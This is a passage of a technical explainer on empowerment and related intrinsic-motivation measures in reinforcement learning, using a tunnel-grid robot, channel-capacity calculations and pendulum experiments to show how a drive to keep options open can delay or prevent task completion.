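# Whether maximising empowerment or control can stop an AI agent from completing its goal

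## Goals, actions and the idea of keeping options open

Empowerment measures how much an artificial agent could influence its surroundings. An agent here is any system that observes its situation and repeatedly chooses actions, such as a robot, a character in a video game, or a program finding its way through a simulated maze. Researchers have built agents that seek out situations of high empowerment, reasoning that an agent with many options is prepared for more of what might happen. But completing a task often means giving up options, and an agent whose objective puts too much weight on keeping them may never complete it.

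Suppose a robot is in an open room, and its goal is at the far end of a tunnel just wide enough for it. The robot can drive in four directions in the room but only forward or back in the tunnel. If its objective puts enough weight on having many possible moves, it drives to the mouth of the tunnel and stays there, even though the route is clear. In *Goal-Directed Empowerment* (2020), Catenacci Volpi and Polani produced this behaviour in a simulated agent, and the same agent went through the tunnel when they put more weight on the task. The agent's planning was sound even when it stayed at the entrance, because waiting there was the best course under its objective.

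### A grid with a tunnel

A very small version of the robot's world is enough to define the terms, and a reader can check every number by hand.

```
# # # # # # # # # # #
# . . . . . # # # # #
# . . . . . # # # # #
# . . C . M 1 2 3 G #
# . . . . . # # # # #
# . . . . . # # # # #
# # # # # # # # # # #
```

The room is five cells by five. C marks its centre and M the cell at the mouth of the tunnel. The tunnel runs through cells 1, 2 and 3 to the goal, G. The robot's five actions are moving one cell up, down, left or right, and staying where it is. If it tries to move into a wall, it stays in place.

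Engineers usually describe such a problem as a Markov decision process. The process consists of states (here the 29 cells), actions (here the five just listed), the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, and rewards, which are numbers the agent receives as it goes. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and the chosen action. In this grid every probability is 0 or 1, because moves always work. Catenacci Volpi and Polani gave their agent the same five actions but made most of their worlds slippery, so that a move went the intended way with probability 0.8 and to each side with probability 0.1.

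The rewards in the small grid follow theirs. The robot gets a reward of −1 for each step it begins outside G and 0 for each step it begins in G. Reaching G earns no bonus, so the robot's only incentive to go there is to stop losing reward.

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. "Stay, wherever you are" is a complete policy, while "go right from C until you reach G" is only part of one because it doesn't cover every state. The return is the total reward the agent collects when it follows a policy. The shortest path from C to G takes six moves, so the best possible return from C is −6, and from M it is −4. A policy is optimal if no other policy yields a higher return from any state. In a slippery world, the comparison uses expected returns, which are averaged over the slips.

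The policy of always staying makes trouble for this arithmetic, since its losses add up without limit. One remedy is a discount factor, written γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 by which each further step of delay multiplies the value of a reward. The return then becomes

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward for the next step, r₂ for the one after, and so on. A reward of 1 on every step, for ever, is worth 1/(1 − γ), which comes to 10 when γ is 0.9. So with that discount factor the robot that stays for ever has a return of −10, and the robot that goes straight from C to G has about −4.7. Discounting keeps endless behaviour comparable with behaviour that ends. It also makes distant losses, and distant gains, count for little.

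G is also an absorbing state, which means that once the robot has entered it, every action keeps it there. Modellers use absorbing states to represent the end of a task, such as a finished game or a delivered parcel. A goal need not be absorbing, however, and the designer could let the robot go back from G into the tunnel. This would make a large difference to a robot that cares about its options, but none to one that cares only about the task, because leaving G would only start its losses again.

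### A drive for agents that have no task

In a Markov decision process, someone has to supply the rewards. Empowerment came out of asking what could guide an agent if nobody did. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv objected to the usual practice of designing a new utility function, a rule that scores situations by how desirable they are, for each system and task. They wanted a score whose definition would stay the same whatever the agent's body or surroundings. Living things offered a partial model, because organisms keep quantities such as temperature and blood sugar within limits by much the same mechanism, although the quantities they regulate differ from one branch of life to another.

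Klyubin and colleagues also had a biological motivation. Their companion paper of the same year, *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control*, points out that a single wrong action can kill an animal, and that evolution has only small populations to work on. Deaths are too rare and come too late for a species to evolve the right response to every situation. An animal would do better with a signal it can use immediately. Sugar concentration is such a signal for a bacterium, social rank for a chimpanzee and a bank balance for a person. The paper argues that more of any of these gives its holder more possible next actions. Players of the board game Othello had reached a similar view when they began judging positions by mobility, the number of moves open to a player.

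Counting moves is too crude for the general case, because different actions can have the same result. As Klyubin and colleagues put it, an agent with a hundred actions that all lead to one perceived outcome has no control at all. If it can reliably bring about two outcomes that it can tell apart, it has two futures to choose from. The agent must be able to perceive the effects of its actions for them to count. A neurosurgeon might see that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but this influence doesn't add to the patient's empowerment if the patient never notices any effect. Empowerment also measures what an agent could do, so an agent can have high empowerment while sitting still.

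This led to the advice "everything else being equal, keep your options open". In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) tested the drive on a standard control engineering problem, a cart carrying a hinged pole. A controller could push the cart left or right, and each time it chose the push that led to more control over the pole's later angle. It kept the pole upright without being given that goal.

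Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment — An Introduction*, use a corkscrew to explain the appeal of keeping options open. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open. They decide this by preferring to be prepared, not by comparing their whole lives with and without it, which nobody could do. The review describes the drive for empowerment as local, because an agent needs to know only how its actions work nearby; universal, because one definition covers any body and any world that probabilities can describe; and independent of any task. It also distinguishes this drive from curiosity, because a curious agent looks for something new to learn, while an agent that already has high empowerment can be content to know very little else about its world.

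Salge and colleagues hypothesise that organisms behave as if they maximised empowerment "in absence of specific goals", though they say that the work so far does not settle whether this is true. For the robot at the tunnel, that qualification matters more than the biology. The original proposal was for an agent with nothing particular to do, and the 2008 paper described more specific tasks as being added to the general drive or developing from it. When a robot has a goal at the end of a tunnel, everything else is not equal. Its failure to arrive is therefore a problem for anyone who expects a drive meant for idle agents to make an agent finish a task, but it does not refute the 2005 idea.

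### Counting options in the grid

Klyubin and colleagues noted that on an endless open grid, a robot with the five actions can be in any of 5 cells after one step and any of 13 after two. Walls lower these numbers. As long as moves never slip and the robot senses its own position, ranking cells by this count gives the same order as ranking them by empowerment, so the count can stand in for empowerment until the proper definition. The counts for the tunnel grid are as follows.

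| Cell | Steps to G | Cells the robot could be in after one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, centre of the room | 6 | 5 | 13 |
| Cell between C and M | 5 | 5 | 13 |
| M, mouth of the tunnel | 4 | 5 | 11 |
| Tunnel cell 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Tunnel cell 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Tunnel cell 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| G, absorbing goal | 0 | 1 | 1 |

From the middle of the room onward, no step towards the goal increases the number of cells the agent can reach in two steps, and most steps reduce it. The largest drop, four cells, occurs when the agent enters the tunnel.

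The count in the last row is low for two reasons. G lies at a dead end, which would limit the two-step count to 3 even if the robot could leave, and making G absorbing reduces it to 1, the lowest possible value. Klyubin and colleagues had suggested treating death the same way: once a predator has eaten the agent, all its actions have the same effect, so its empowerment is zero. An agent that maximises empowerment therefore has a built-in reason to avoid dying, which they considered an advantage. But a finished task, modelled as an absorbing state, gets the same score as a destroyed robot.

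"Control" and "controllability" here mean the agent's influence over its environment, not people's ability to direct, correct or switch off the agent, which is what "control" often means in discussions of AI safety. Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering physical systems, defines controllability more strictly. A system is controllable if suitable inputs can bring it from any state to any other. The tunnel grid would meet this definition if not for G, which the agent can enter but not leave.

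### Late, short, or never on the way

People who say a drive for control "blocks" a goal may mean any of three outcomes, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The agent may complete the task late. It may stay in the room for twenty steps before driving through, for an undiscounted return of −26 when −6 was possible. If the building has a more open route around, the agent may take that instead, as Catenacci Volpi and Polani's agent did in another grid. Whether the delay matters depends on what is lost by finishing late.

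The agent may instead stop short. It heads for the goal but stops at M or a little way into the tunnel, and stays there although the route is open. This only counts as stopping short if the route is open, because if the tunnel were blocked, no policy would reach G and the objective would not be the cause.

The remaining possibility is that the agent never heads for the goal. It settles or wanders in the middle of the room, and G has no effect on its choices. If an agent stops short at M, it is already responding to the goal, and giving the task somewhat more weight may get it there. An agent that ignores G needs a different fix, because its objective may not include the task at all.

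The return is a poor guide to which of these has happened, so one has to check where the agent goes. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that stays at C or M for ever has a return of −10 from then on. A robot that takes fifty steps to reach G has a return of −9.95, almost the same as one that never gets there.

### What control is for

The other thing to settle about any such agent is what part control plays in its design.

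In the pole experiment, the agent's only objective was control. An agent with only that objective completes a task only where the task coincides with having many options, as balancing a pole does. The task in the tunnel grid does not. A robot that maximises the two-step count has no reason to leave C, and if someone places it in the tunnel, it will drive back out.

Elsewhere control is one term in the objective and the task is another. Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, studied agents that receive an ordinary task reward and value empowerment as well, in the hope that the second would steer them to good behaviour early in learning. A designer who combines the two has to choose a task weight, the number that sets how much the task counts against control, and the choice can decide which outcome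 follows. Suppose, as a toy rule, that the robot scores each cell by its two-step count minus w times the number of steps left to G, and moves to a neighbouring cell only if that cell scores higher. Each step nearer the goal then gains it w. Starting from C, it behaves like this:

- With w at 0, it stays at C.
- With w between 0 and 2, it moves one cell to the right and stops, because stepping to M would cost two options.
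- With w between 2 and 4, it stops at M, because entering the tunnel would cost four.
- With w above 4, it goes all the way to G.

The room, the tunnel and the robot's abilities stay the same across these cases. The rule is short-sighted because it compares only neighbouring cells. A robot that adds up rewards over a long future makes a different calculation.

Control can also be a means to something else. Rasheed, Polani and Catenacci Volpi, in *Leveraging Empowerment to Model Tool Use in Reinforcement Learning*, use a form of empowerment to help an agent discover tools, so that it learns tasks involving them faster. Control can be a means even when no designer has put it into the objective. A robot rewarded only for reaching G may still detour to fetch a key or recharge its battery, and arrive later than the shortest route would allow. But it has no reason to wait at M, because it has no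 use for the options it would lose in the tunnel.

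## How an agent's control over its future is measured

Counting the cells a robot can reach is a good measure of its control if its moves never fail. If the robot can slip, the count is misleading, because the robot may end up in many different places without having chosen any of them. Empowerment handles both cases using information theory, the mathematics of communication. It treats the agent's actions as the signal sent and the state the agent later observes as the signal received.

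### Information sent from actions to outcomes

Entropy measures uncertainty. If an outcome S takes the value s with probability p(s), its entropy is

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

where the sum runs over all values and the unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, a fair draw among eight cells has 3 bits, and a certain outcome has none. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For an action A and the state S that follows it,

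I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

where H(S | A) is the average uncertainty about the state that remains for someone who knows the action. The first term grows with the variety of outcomes. The second takes away the variety that the action does not explain.

Suppose a robot can steer left or right, and its steering goes the wrong way 10% of the time. If it picks each direction half of the time, it ends up on each side half of the time, so H(S) is 1 bit. Knowing which way it steered still leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about where it went. The mutual information is therefore 0.53 bits, compared with 1 bit for perfect steering. At an error rate of 50% it falls to 0, although the robot still reaches both sides. At 100% it is back to 1 bit, because the robot's choice again determines where it goes, even though it always goes the opposite way.

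These figures depend on how often the robot picks each action. If it always steers left, the mutual information is 0 because its action never varies. Empowerment measures what the agent could do, so it is the largest mutual information over all possible mixes of actions. Engineers call this maximum the channel capacity, the most information a noisy link can carry reliably. For the faulty steering, an even mix gives the maximum, so the capacity is also 0.53 bits.

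Empowerment over a horizon of h steps applies the same idea to whole sequences of actions:

Eₕ(s) = max I(A₁, …, Aₕ; Sₕ | start in s)

The maximum is over all probability distributions on sequences of h actions, and Sₕ is the state the agent observes at the end. The sequence is fixed in advance, so the agent can't adjust its later actions to what it observes along the way. Salge and colleagues cite an example in which allowing such feedback raised empowerment, though most work leaves it out to keep the calculation manageable.

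The mix of actions that attains the maximum is hypothetical, so an agent that maximises empowerment doesn't have to follow it. The agent calculates the empowerment of each state it can reach and moves to the one with the highest value.

The probabilities must describe what happens when someone sets the action, because correlation isn't control. People carry umbrellas on days when the streets get wet, so umbrellas help predict wet streets, but carrying one doesn't make it rain. The agent also has to know its situation. Suppose there are two rooms, each with two buttons and a lamp, and the button that turns the lamp on in one room turns it off in the other. An agent that knows which room it is in has 1 bit of empowerment over the lamp. If it can't tell and the rooms are equally likely, each button turns the lamp on half of the time, so the agent's empowerment is 0.

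Empowerment counts every distinguishable outcome, whether or not it is useful. Two related measures take goals into account. POWER averages the return an agent could achieve over many possible reward functions. Goal-directed empowerment counts only action sequences that on average keep the expected task return above a chosen level.

### The tunnel grid in bits

When actions never fail, the action explains the outcome completely and H(S | A) is 0. Empowerment is then the largest possible entropy of the final state. Entropy is largest when all reachable states are equally likely, so for N reachable states

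Eₕ(s) = log₂ N

In the five-action grid, the robot has 5 × 5 = 25 sequences of two actions. The table gives the resulting empowerment in four kinds of place. For comparison, the last column gives the mutual information when the robot picks all 25 sequences equally often.

| Place | Cells within two steps | Empowerment (bits) | Information from an even mix of sequences (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 13 | 3.70 | 3.54 |
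| One-cell-wide corridor | 5 | 2.32 | 1.88 |
| Dead end of the corridor | 3 | 1.58 | 1.08 |
| Absorbing goal | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An even mix understates the robot's control most when many sequences lead to the same result. In the corridor, for example, moving up or down has the same effect as staying put. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012) give a more extreme example in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*. An agent has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. An even mix yields about 0.08 bits, which suggests almost no control, but empowerment is 1 bit because the agent can choose between two results.

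The same paper works through a world of three states, one of them absorbing. In one of the other two, the agent's two actions lead to different outcomes. Over five steps there are 32 possible action sequences, many of which end in the absorbing state. If every sequence is equally likely, the effective number of options from this state falls from 2 at one step to 1.14 at five. If the probabilities are chosen to maximise that number, it stays at 2. In the absorbing state it is 1, or zero bits, at every horizon. The risk of falling into the absorbing state later therefore does not lower the score of the state before it, as long as the agent still has a choice there.

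The ranking also depends on the horizon. In the 10 × 10 maze that Klyubin and colleagues used to introduce the measure, five-step empowerment ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, or about 11 to 46 reachable cells. With a one-step horizon, a robot on an open field scores no higher than one in a small room whose walls are a step away. A very long horizon erases the differences, because the agent can get anywhere from anywhere. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", since an all-powerful agent sees no structure in the world.

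With a horizon of ten steps or more, the robot in the tunnel grid can reach all 29 cells from any cell except G. The room and the tunnel then both score 4.86 bits, while G still scores 0. The longer horizon removes the robot's reason to avoid the tunnel, but not its reason to avoid finishing at G. If the robot could leave G again, G would also score 4.86 bits and the robot would have no reason to avoid it.

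### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

With noise, one usually has to search for the best mix of action sequences. The standard method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published separately in 1972. The algorithm uses p(a), the probability of sequence a in the current mix, and p(s | a), the probability that a leads to state s.

1. Give every sequence the same probability.
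2. Work out how likely each final state is under the current mix: q(s) = Σ p(a) p(s | a), summing over the sequences.
3. For each sequence, compute d(a) = Σ p(s | a) ln[p(s | a) / q(s)], summing over the final states. This number is large when the sequence leads to states that the rest of the mix seldom reaches.
4. Multiply each p(a) by e raised to the power d(a), then divide all the results by their sum so that they add up to 1.
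5. Go back to step 2 with the new mix, and stop when the average of d(a) over the mix hardly changes.

That average is the empowerment in natural units, and dividing it by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts it to bits. d(a) is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The average works because mutual information is the expected divergence between the outcomes of a particular action and the outcomes overall, as Kiefer (2025) explains in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*.

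A robot is outside a door that sticks. If it waits, it stays outside. If it pushes, it gets through half of the time. When it is equally likely to wait or push, it gets through with probability 0.25, and d is 0.288 for waiting and 0.144 for pushing. Step 4 then lowers the probability of pushing from 0.5 to 0.464. As the steps repeat, the estimate of empowerment rises from 0.311 bits to 0.317 and then 0.320, and settles at 0.322 bits when the probability of pushing is 0.4. Waiting gets the higher probability because its result is certain.

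In a world without noise, the calculation needs only one round. It gives each reachable state the same total probability, however many sequences lead to it, which produces the log₂ N result again. Every sequence must start with a probability above zero, because each round multiplies the probabilities and a zero would stay zero. The main problem is the number of sequences. With five actions, there are 3,125 sequences of five steps and nearly ten million of ten steps.

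### Control theory and linear systems

Positions and speeds are real numbers, which can hold unlimited information. Without noise, an agent could encode any amount of information in the exact strength of one push, so its empowerment would be infinite. A finite value therefore requires some noise and a limit on the inputs, because very large pushes would drown out any noise.

Control theory had its own ways of measuring influence long before empowerment. They are simplest for linear systems, which change by the rule

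x′ = Fx + Bu + noise

Here x is a list of n numbers describing the state, u is the input and x′ is the next state. The matrix F describes how the system moves without input, and the matrix B describes how the input affects it. For example, if the system is a cart on a frictionless rail, each step adds the cart's speed to its position and the push u to its speed.

Rudolf Kalman's rank test determines whether such a system, without noise, is controllable in the strict sense. The system is controllable if the columns of B, FB, F²B and so on up to Fⁿ⁻¹B point in n independent directions. For the cart, B is (0, 1), because a push changes only the speed at first. FB is (1, 1), because one step later the changed speed has also moved the cart. These two directions are independent, so the cart is controllable.

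The test gives a yes or a no. The controllability Gramian also shows how much effort each change takes:

Wₕ = BBᵀ + (FB)(FB)ᵀ + … + (Fʰ⁻¹B)(Fʰ⁻¹B)ᵀ

where ᵀ turns a column into a row. To shift the state after h steps by an amount d, compared with where it would have drifted, the agent needs a total squared input of at least dᵀWₕ⁻¹d. Over two steps, one extra unit of speed costs the cart 1. One extra unit of position with the speed unchanged costs 2, since the cart has to push forward and then back.

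The Gramian leads directly to empowerment. Suppose noise of variance N blurs every direction of the final state equally, and the average total squared input may not exceed a budget P. Then

Eₕ = max ½ Σ log₂(1 + λᵢPᵢ / N)

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the Gramian, the strengths of its independent directions, and the maximum is over ways of dividing P into shares Pᵢ. The best division is called water-filling. The strongest direction gets everything until the gain from adding more there drops to what the next direction would give. For the cart over two steps the strengths are 2.62 and 0.38. With N = 1 and P = 1, the whole budget goes to the stronger direction and empowerment is 0.93 bits. With P = 10 the shares are about 6.1 and 3.9, and empowerment is 2.70 bits. Salge and colleagues print this formula with singular values of the matrix that links inputs to final states, and so do Tiomkin,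 Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*. Those singular values need squaring, which turns them into the λᵢ used here.

The formula does not include the starting state. After h steps, the cart is where it would have drifted without any pushes, plus the effect of the pushes, plus noise. A different start changes only the drift, which moves all the possible outcomes by the same amount, so they remain as easy to tell apart. A cart at rest beside its goal and a cart speeding away from it both have 0.93 bits of empowerment. An agent that maximises empowerment in such a system has no reason to prefer one state to another.

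Any preference among states must come from something the linear model leaves out, such as a wall, noise that varies from place to place, a motor that is weaker in some positions, or nonlinear dynamics. In the tunnel grid, it comes entirely from the walls and the absorbing goal.

To handle nonlinear dynamics, Tiomkin and colleagues follow the path the system would take if the agent did nothing, and treat small pushes as linear disturbances of that path. The strengths λᵢ then depend on where the path starts. Near the top of a pendulum's swing, gravity makes a small push grow, while near the bottom it pulls the pendulum back. They found that empowerment was highest with the pendulum upright.

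Changing the budget can reverse such a ranking. For example, one state might have a single direction of strength 4 and another might have two directions of strength 2, with N = 1 in both. At P = 1, the first has 1.16 bits and the second has 1.00. At P = 4, the first has 2.04 bits and the second has 2.32. Salge and colleagues saw this kind of reversal in a pendulum, where a larger budget raised the score of the hanging position. Which state the agent prefers can therefore depend on how strong the designer assumes the motor is.

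### Measures that reward variety itself

*Causal Entropic Forces* (2013), by Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer, proposes a force that pushes a physical system towards states with a greater variety of possible future paths over a fixed period. The force is proportional to how steeply the entropy of those paths rises from one state to the next. Unlike empowerment, it also counts variety that the agent doesn't control. For example, a robot might be able to choose reliably between four exits in one room, while a turntable in another room throws it out of one of eight exits at random. The entropy of the exits is 2 bits in the first room and 3 bits in the second, so the force favours the room with the turntable. Empowerment is 2 bits in the first room and 0 in the second. Tiomkin and colleagues describe a "kicked" variant of the force, in which the agent chooses only the first action, and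 variation it doesn't control no longer counts.

The maximum occupancy principle rewards an agent for actually taking varied paths. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, define the value of a state as the expected sum, over all future steps t, of

γᵗ [α H(A | sₜ) + β H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ)]

The first entropy is over the agent's choice of action, and the second is over the next state, given that choice. The weight α is positive, and β is zero or more. An agent that always sits still has no action entropy, even if its empowerment is high. In a cart-and-pole simulation, the agent following this principle kept swinging the pole from side to side over a wide range of angles.

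When β is positive, the second term rewards the same unpredictability that empowerment subtracts. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues note that a negative β would give an approximation to empowerment. Unlike empowerment, this approximation would add up step by step like an ordinary reward. In *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior*, Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues (2026) present empowerment and maximum occupancy as variations on the single aim of maximising the entropy of paths through actions and states.

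A finished task can score differently on different measures. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues assume that an absorbing state leaves the agent one action, "stay", so the state gives no entropy and the agent avoids it. But in the tunnel grid the robot still has five actions at G, although none of them does anything. With α = 1 and β = 0, choosing among five actions at random earns ln 5, about 1.61, per step in every state, including G. The best policy is therefore to move at random, and the robot eventually enters G and stays there. If the designer leaves only one action at G, the robot avoids the goal, even though nothing physical has changed.

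| Measure | Only "stay" is available | Five actions, none with any effect | Only "stay", but chance keeps moving the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Entropy of future paths, as in causal entropic forces | 0 | 0 | Above 0 |
| Maximum occupancy | 0 | As high as anywhere in the grid | Above 0 if β is positive |

Kiefer argues that whether maximum-occupancy agents seem goal-directed depends on a kind of survival instinct, which is implicit in how the modeller divides the system into actions and states. The grid example supports his argument, because the actions the modeller lists for G determine whether the robot avoids it.

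A common variant of action entropy also removes the aversion. It scores the agent's choices by how close they stay to a default policy. If the default is to pick evenly among the available actions, an agent can get the top score of zero in every state, regardless of how many actions are available. A finished state with one action then scores as high as any other, and Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show that the best policy is again a random walk.

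Tasks don't always end in an absorbing state. Jung and colleagues computed three-step empowerment for a simulated taxi that picks up a passenger and delivers them somewhere in a 5 × 5 grid. After each delivery, the simulation put the taxi back in the centre and created a new passenger. With a passenger on board, empowerment rose at the destination and in the cells up to two steps away, because completing the delivery was an option the taxi didn't have elsewhere. A taxi maximising empowerment would therefore have tended to move towards the destination.

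### Estimating empowerment from experience

The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm requires the probability of each outcome, which a robot often has to learn. Jung and colleagues learned the effects of single steps using Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that predicts an outcome with a margin of error, and chained the predictions to look three or five steps ahead. They passed only the average prediction from each step to the next, which understates the noise and would tend to overstate empowerment, but they judged the error negligible over such short horizons. To estimate d(a) for each sequence of actions, they averaged over random samples from the predicted outcomes. The computation in each round of the algorithm grows with the square of the number of sequences.

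Dividing a continuous space into cells is simpler but can create false differences in measured control between positions. Salge and colleagues describe an agent that moves 0.2 units at a time along a line and whose position is rounded to the nearest whole number. The agent seems to have two possible outcomes at 1.5 but only one at 1.0, although the line is the same everywhere.

Variational methods avoid listing all the sequences. Shakir Mohamed and Danilo Rezende introduced one for empowerment in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015). A neural network sees where the agent started and where it ended up, and learns to guess which actions it took. If the network guesses well, the actions must have left their mark on the outcome. Its success gives a lower bound on the mutual information:

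I(A; S) ≥ H(A) + average of ln q(a | s)

where q(a | s) is the probability the network gives to the actions the agent really took. Kiefer's 2025 paper treats the empowerment objective itself as a form of variational inference, the general technique of fitting an adjustable distribution to one that is hard to compute. Moreno-Bote and colleagues favour path entropy partly because it adds up over time, so that a learner can split the problem into smaller ones. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues had already used this property to train a simulated four-legged robot with a standard reinforcement learning method and no task reward.

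Errors in any of these estimates can look like preferences. Salge and colleagues point out that a region scores low if the agent's model of it is uncertain, and that such a region is hard to distinguish from one that really is random. A network trained on little data from a region will predict poorly there, and its lower bound will be too low. So a trained agent may stay out of a tunnel because the tunnel offers few options, or because the agent has too little experience of it to estimate them accurately.

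## What an agent does when control is its only objective

Empowerment gives each state a score, but an agent still needs a rule for choosing actions based on those scores. In most of the experiments here, the agent follows a greedy rule, moving at every step to whichever next state has the highest empowerment. The agent looks several steps ahead to score each state, but it compares only the states it can reach in one step.

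In the tunnel grid with a two-step horizon, a robot that starts in tunnel cell 3 compares the number of cells reachable from cell 2 (5), its present cell (4) and G (1), and moves to cell 2. It continues through cell 1 and M to the cell between M and C, from which it can reach 13 cells. It then stays there or moves back and forth between that cell and C, which has the same count.

*Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2020) separates the agent's policy from the probability distribution over action sequences that attains the channel capacity, and uses that distribution only to estimate empowerment. A robot that chose its actions from this distribution would enter G one time in four from tunnel cell 3, and would eventually end up there from anywhere in the grid, whereas the greedy robot never enters G.

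*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that empowerment depends on the state, the dynamics and the available actions, not on the agent's policy. The agent therefore can't raise a state's empowerment by behaving differently there. It can only move to a state with higher empowerment, and it may then stay in a small area from which it could reach many other states.

A greedy agent can also get stuck. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, note that it stays idle when every next state scores lower than the present one, even if a much better state is a few steps away. An agent trained by reinforcement learning to maximise its total empowerment over time can do better. Suppose its current state is worth 3 bits, and it must pass through two states worth 2 bits each to reach one where it will have 4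 bits forever. With a discount factor of γ, staying is worth 3/(1 − γ) and crossing is worth 2 + 2γ + 4γ²/(1 − γ). Crossing is better if γ is above about 0.71, but the greedy agent stays where it is.

### Pendulum, bicycle and acrobot

Jung and colleagues tested the greedy rule on three simulated machines that engineers use as standard control exercises. Designers normally reward the controller for keeping the machine upright, but these agents had no task reward. The experimenters gave them the correct equations of motion with a little added noise.

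The pendulum was a one-metre pole with a motor at its pivot. It began hanging down, and the motor was too weak to lift it in one sweep, so the agent first had to swing it back and forth. The agent chose among five torques and looked three steps ahead, comparing 125 possible sequences. It swung the pole up without wasted motion and balanced it for the rest of the 20-second run. Jung and colleagues also computed the best controller for the explicit task of getting the pole upright as fast as possible and keeping it there, and it behaved almost identically to the agent.

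The bicycle moved at a constant 10 km/h, and the agent could shift the rider's weight or turn the handlebar. Once the bicycle leaned more than 12 degrees, it counted as fallen and the agent's actions had no further effect. The experimenters tried 143 combinations of starting lean and rate of tipping. The agent kept the bicycle up for 20 seconds from a wide range of them, and in many of the remaining cases no controller could have prevented the fall. One failure disappeared when they used more random samples to estimate empowerment.

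The acrobot resembles a gymnast on a high bar, with two rigid links and a motor only at the hips. It is much harder to control, and the agent needed a five-step horizon. The agent swung up from hanging and held a handstand, where its empowerment was highest.

None of these agents received a reward for being upright, but the experimenters used their knowledge of the task in other ways. One of the acrobot's three actions was a "balance" action that they had built from the equations of motion near the handstand. The agent could not have held the handstand with only the other two actions, full push and full counter-push, though the balance action can't explain the swing-up because it was useless far from the handstand. The experimenters also set the horizon by trial, looking for the shortest one that produced the desired effect, and they had no systematic method for choosing the noise. With too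 little noise, almost every state has the maximum score, and with too much, the agent can't tell its actions apart. The experiments therefore show that empowerment can produce these behaviours at suitable settings, but not that it would do so at settings chosen without knowing the task.

Zhao and colleagues later obtained similar behaviour by training a neural network to estimate empowerment. Their agent balanced a pendulum, even when it saw only images. In a task with a pole on a cart, it ended with the pole about as close to vertical as agents rewarded for the pole's angle did. It also kept a one-legged hopping robot standing, though the only comparison there was with random actions, which made the robot fall. Performance depended on how well empowerment was estimated. All three estimation methods they compared brought a ball to the centre of a box, but only theirs consistently balanced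 the pendulum.

### Learning the pendulum from scratch

Jung and colleagues also ran a pendulum agent that had to learn the equations of motion, with the pole returning to its hanging position every 500 steps. To make the agent explore what it knew little about, they adjusted each score to

E + u(log N − E)

where E is the estimated empowerment, N is the number of action sequences, and u rises from 0 for the most certain predictions to 1 for the least certain. Since log N is the highest empowerment possible, the agent treated an unfamiliar state as if it offered every option. It therefore went to look, and the bonus faded as its predictions improved.

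They compared this agent with RMAX, an established algorithm that also learns a model as it goes but minimises an explicit penalty. The penalty was 1 for each step outside a small region around the upright position and close to 0 for each step inside it. RMAX divides the space of angles and speeds into a grid.

| Agent | Grid size | Episodes until behaviour settled |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | none | 3 |
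| RMAX | 25 | 23 |
| RMAX | 50 | 60 |
| RMAX | 75 | 117 |
| RMAX | 100 | 165 |

Jung and colleagues report that the empowerment agent performed worse than RMAX once both had settled, "about 56 versus 78". Their graph plots costs, so the 78 must be the empowerment agent's. That agent spent roughly 20 more steps of each episode away from the upright position than RMAX did.

The difference in learning speed has more than one cause. RMAX treats every unvisited grid cell as more attractive than the goal, so it explores almost everything before it settles. The empowerment agent's statistical model could generalise from a few observations to nearby states. RMAX also had to discover where the cost was low, and most of its early experience did not help with this because the cost was the same nearly everywhere. The test shows that empowerment was a useful guide for controlling this pendulum, but not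 how much of the speed came from the objective and how much from the model.

### A target at the wrong angle

The same paper gives a counterexample in which the task is to hold the pole at an oblique angle. The task is feasible, because with the weight, length and motor in the experiment, half the motor's full torque would support the pole about 15 degrees from vertical. An agent that maximises empowerment would still bring the pole upright and keep it there. It would do the same if the designer moved the target to 15 degrees on the other side, because the target plays no part in its calculation.

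Jung and colleagues reply that holding an arbitrary angle seems unnatural if nothing else is specified, and that balancing upright is the least biased choice. That is reasonable for an agent without instructions, but it doesn't help a designer who needs the pole held at 15 degrees.

They accept that a maze raises the same difficulty, since its goal can be in any cell. Empowerment there approximates centrality, a measure from network mathematics. The agent goes roughly to the place with the smallest average distance to a randomly chosen goal. A goalkeeper facing a penalty stands in the middle of the goal for a similar reason.

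If each of the 29 cells in the tunnel grid is equally likely to become the goal, a robot waiting at C will be 2.69 steps away from it on average. The average is 2.72 steps from the next cell towards the tunnel and 3.10 from M. C, which shares the highest two-step count, is therefore the best place to wait for instructions. But if the robot is told to go to G, it must take six steps, and an objective that consists only of empowerment gives it no reason to start. The argument for waiting at a central cell also assumes that every step counts equally, and Jung and colleagues leave aside tasks in which some actions are penalised more heavily than others.

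### Gateways beyond the horizon

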